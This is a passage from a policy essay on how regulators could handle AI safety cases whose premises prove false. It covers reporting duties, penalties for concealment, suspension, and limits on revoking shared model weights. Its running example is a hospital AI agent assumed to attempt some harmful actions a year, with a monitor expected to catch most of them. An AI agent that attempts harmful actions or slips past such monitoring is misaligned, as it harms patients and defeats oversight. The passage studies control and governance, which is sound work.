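A developer that learns an important premise is false should have to tell the regulator within a fixed time. Some existing duties are similar. The FAA's interim policy covers changes that affect a certification assumption, UN Regulation 185 requires manufacturers to report on their cars' safety in service, and state AI laws require reports of serious incidents. But these duties may not cover a premise that was false from the start or that becomes false long before it causes an incident. The new duty should therefore apply however the developer finds out, whether from an indicator, a customer or a published paper.

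A reporting duty can discourage developers from looking for failed premises. If every failed premise led to a fine, a company would have good reason to choose indicators that rarely change. The regulator should be lenient when a company promptly reports an honest mistake, and should mainly penalize late reports and failures to carry out promised monitoring.

The response should depend on how much of the safety margin is left. If the hospital monitor's detection rate falls from 94% to 92%, the expected number of serious incidents rises from 0.12 to 0.16 a year. That is still below the limit, so the agent can keep working while the company investigates. At 88%, the figure is 0.24, and the agent should lose access to live systems. Suspending the agent is also risky, because hospitals that rely on it may have nobody else to repair their software. Before approval, the company should have to show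 how those hospitals would manage without it.

Suspension is possible only if the developer still controls the system. Brännvall and colleagues point out that a company can withdraw a service that answers queries, but not a model's weights once it has shared them. A regulator therefore can't usefully revoke its approval of a weight release. It should require a wider safety margin before approving one, because the premises have to stay true for as long as anyone keeps a copy of the weights.

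A developer should not be able to get a suspended system approved again just by replacing the false premise with a weaker one. If the hospital agent's company now assumes 88% detection, it has to recalculate the risk and find another way to meet the limit. For example, it could restrict the agent's tools so that the agent attempts at most 150 harmful actions a year instead of 200, which would reduce the expected number of incidents to 0.18. The assessor should also recheck any other premise that rested on the same tests or came from the same team.

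Knowingly giving a regulator a false premise deserves a much heavier penalty than doing so by mistake. In January 2021, Boeing settled a criminal charge by admitting that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS and agreeing to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines. Prosecutors charged only one of the pilots, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. Proving what an individual knew is hard, but a dated premise list makes it easier. If the hospital agent's company had left the older 97% test off its list, an internal email about that test would be strong evidence of concealment.

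If developers were liable only for premises they knew to be false, they could protect themselves by not checking. The rule should also cover premises that the developer had no reasonable grounds to believe, much as the state laws' ban on misleading statements does. But liability can also make companies say less. Dwork and colleagues suggest that firms keep their privacy statements vague partly because they could be liable if their practices don't match those statements. Liability for false premises will work only if developers must also state their premises and give numbers wherever the safety proof uses them.
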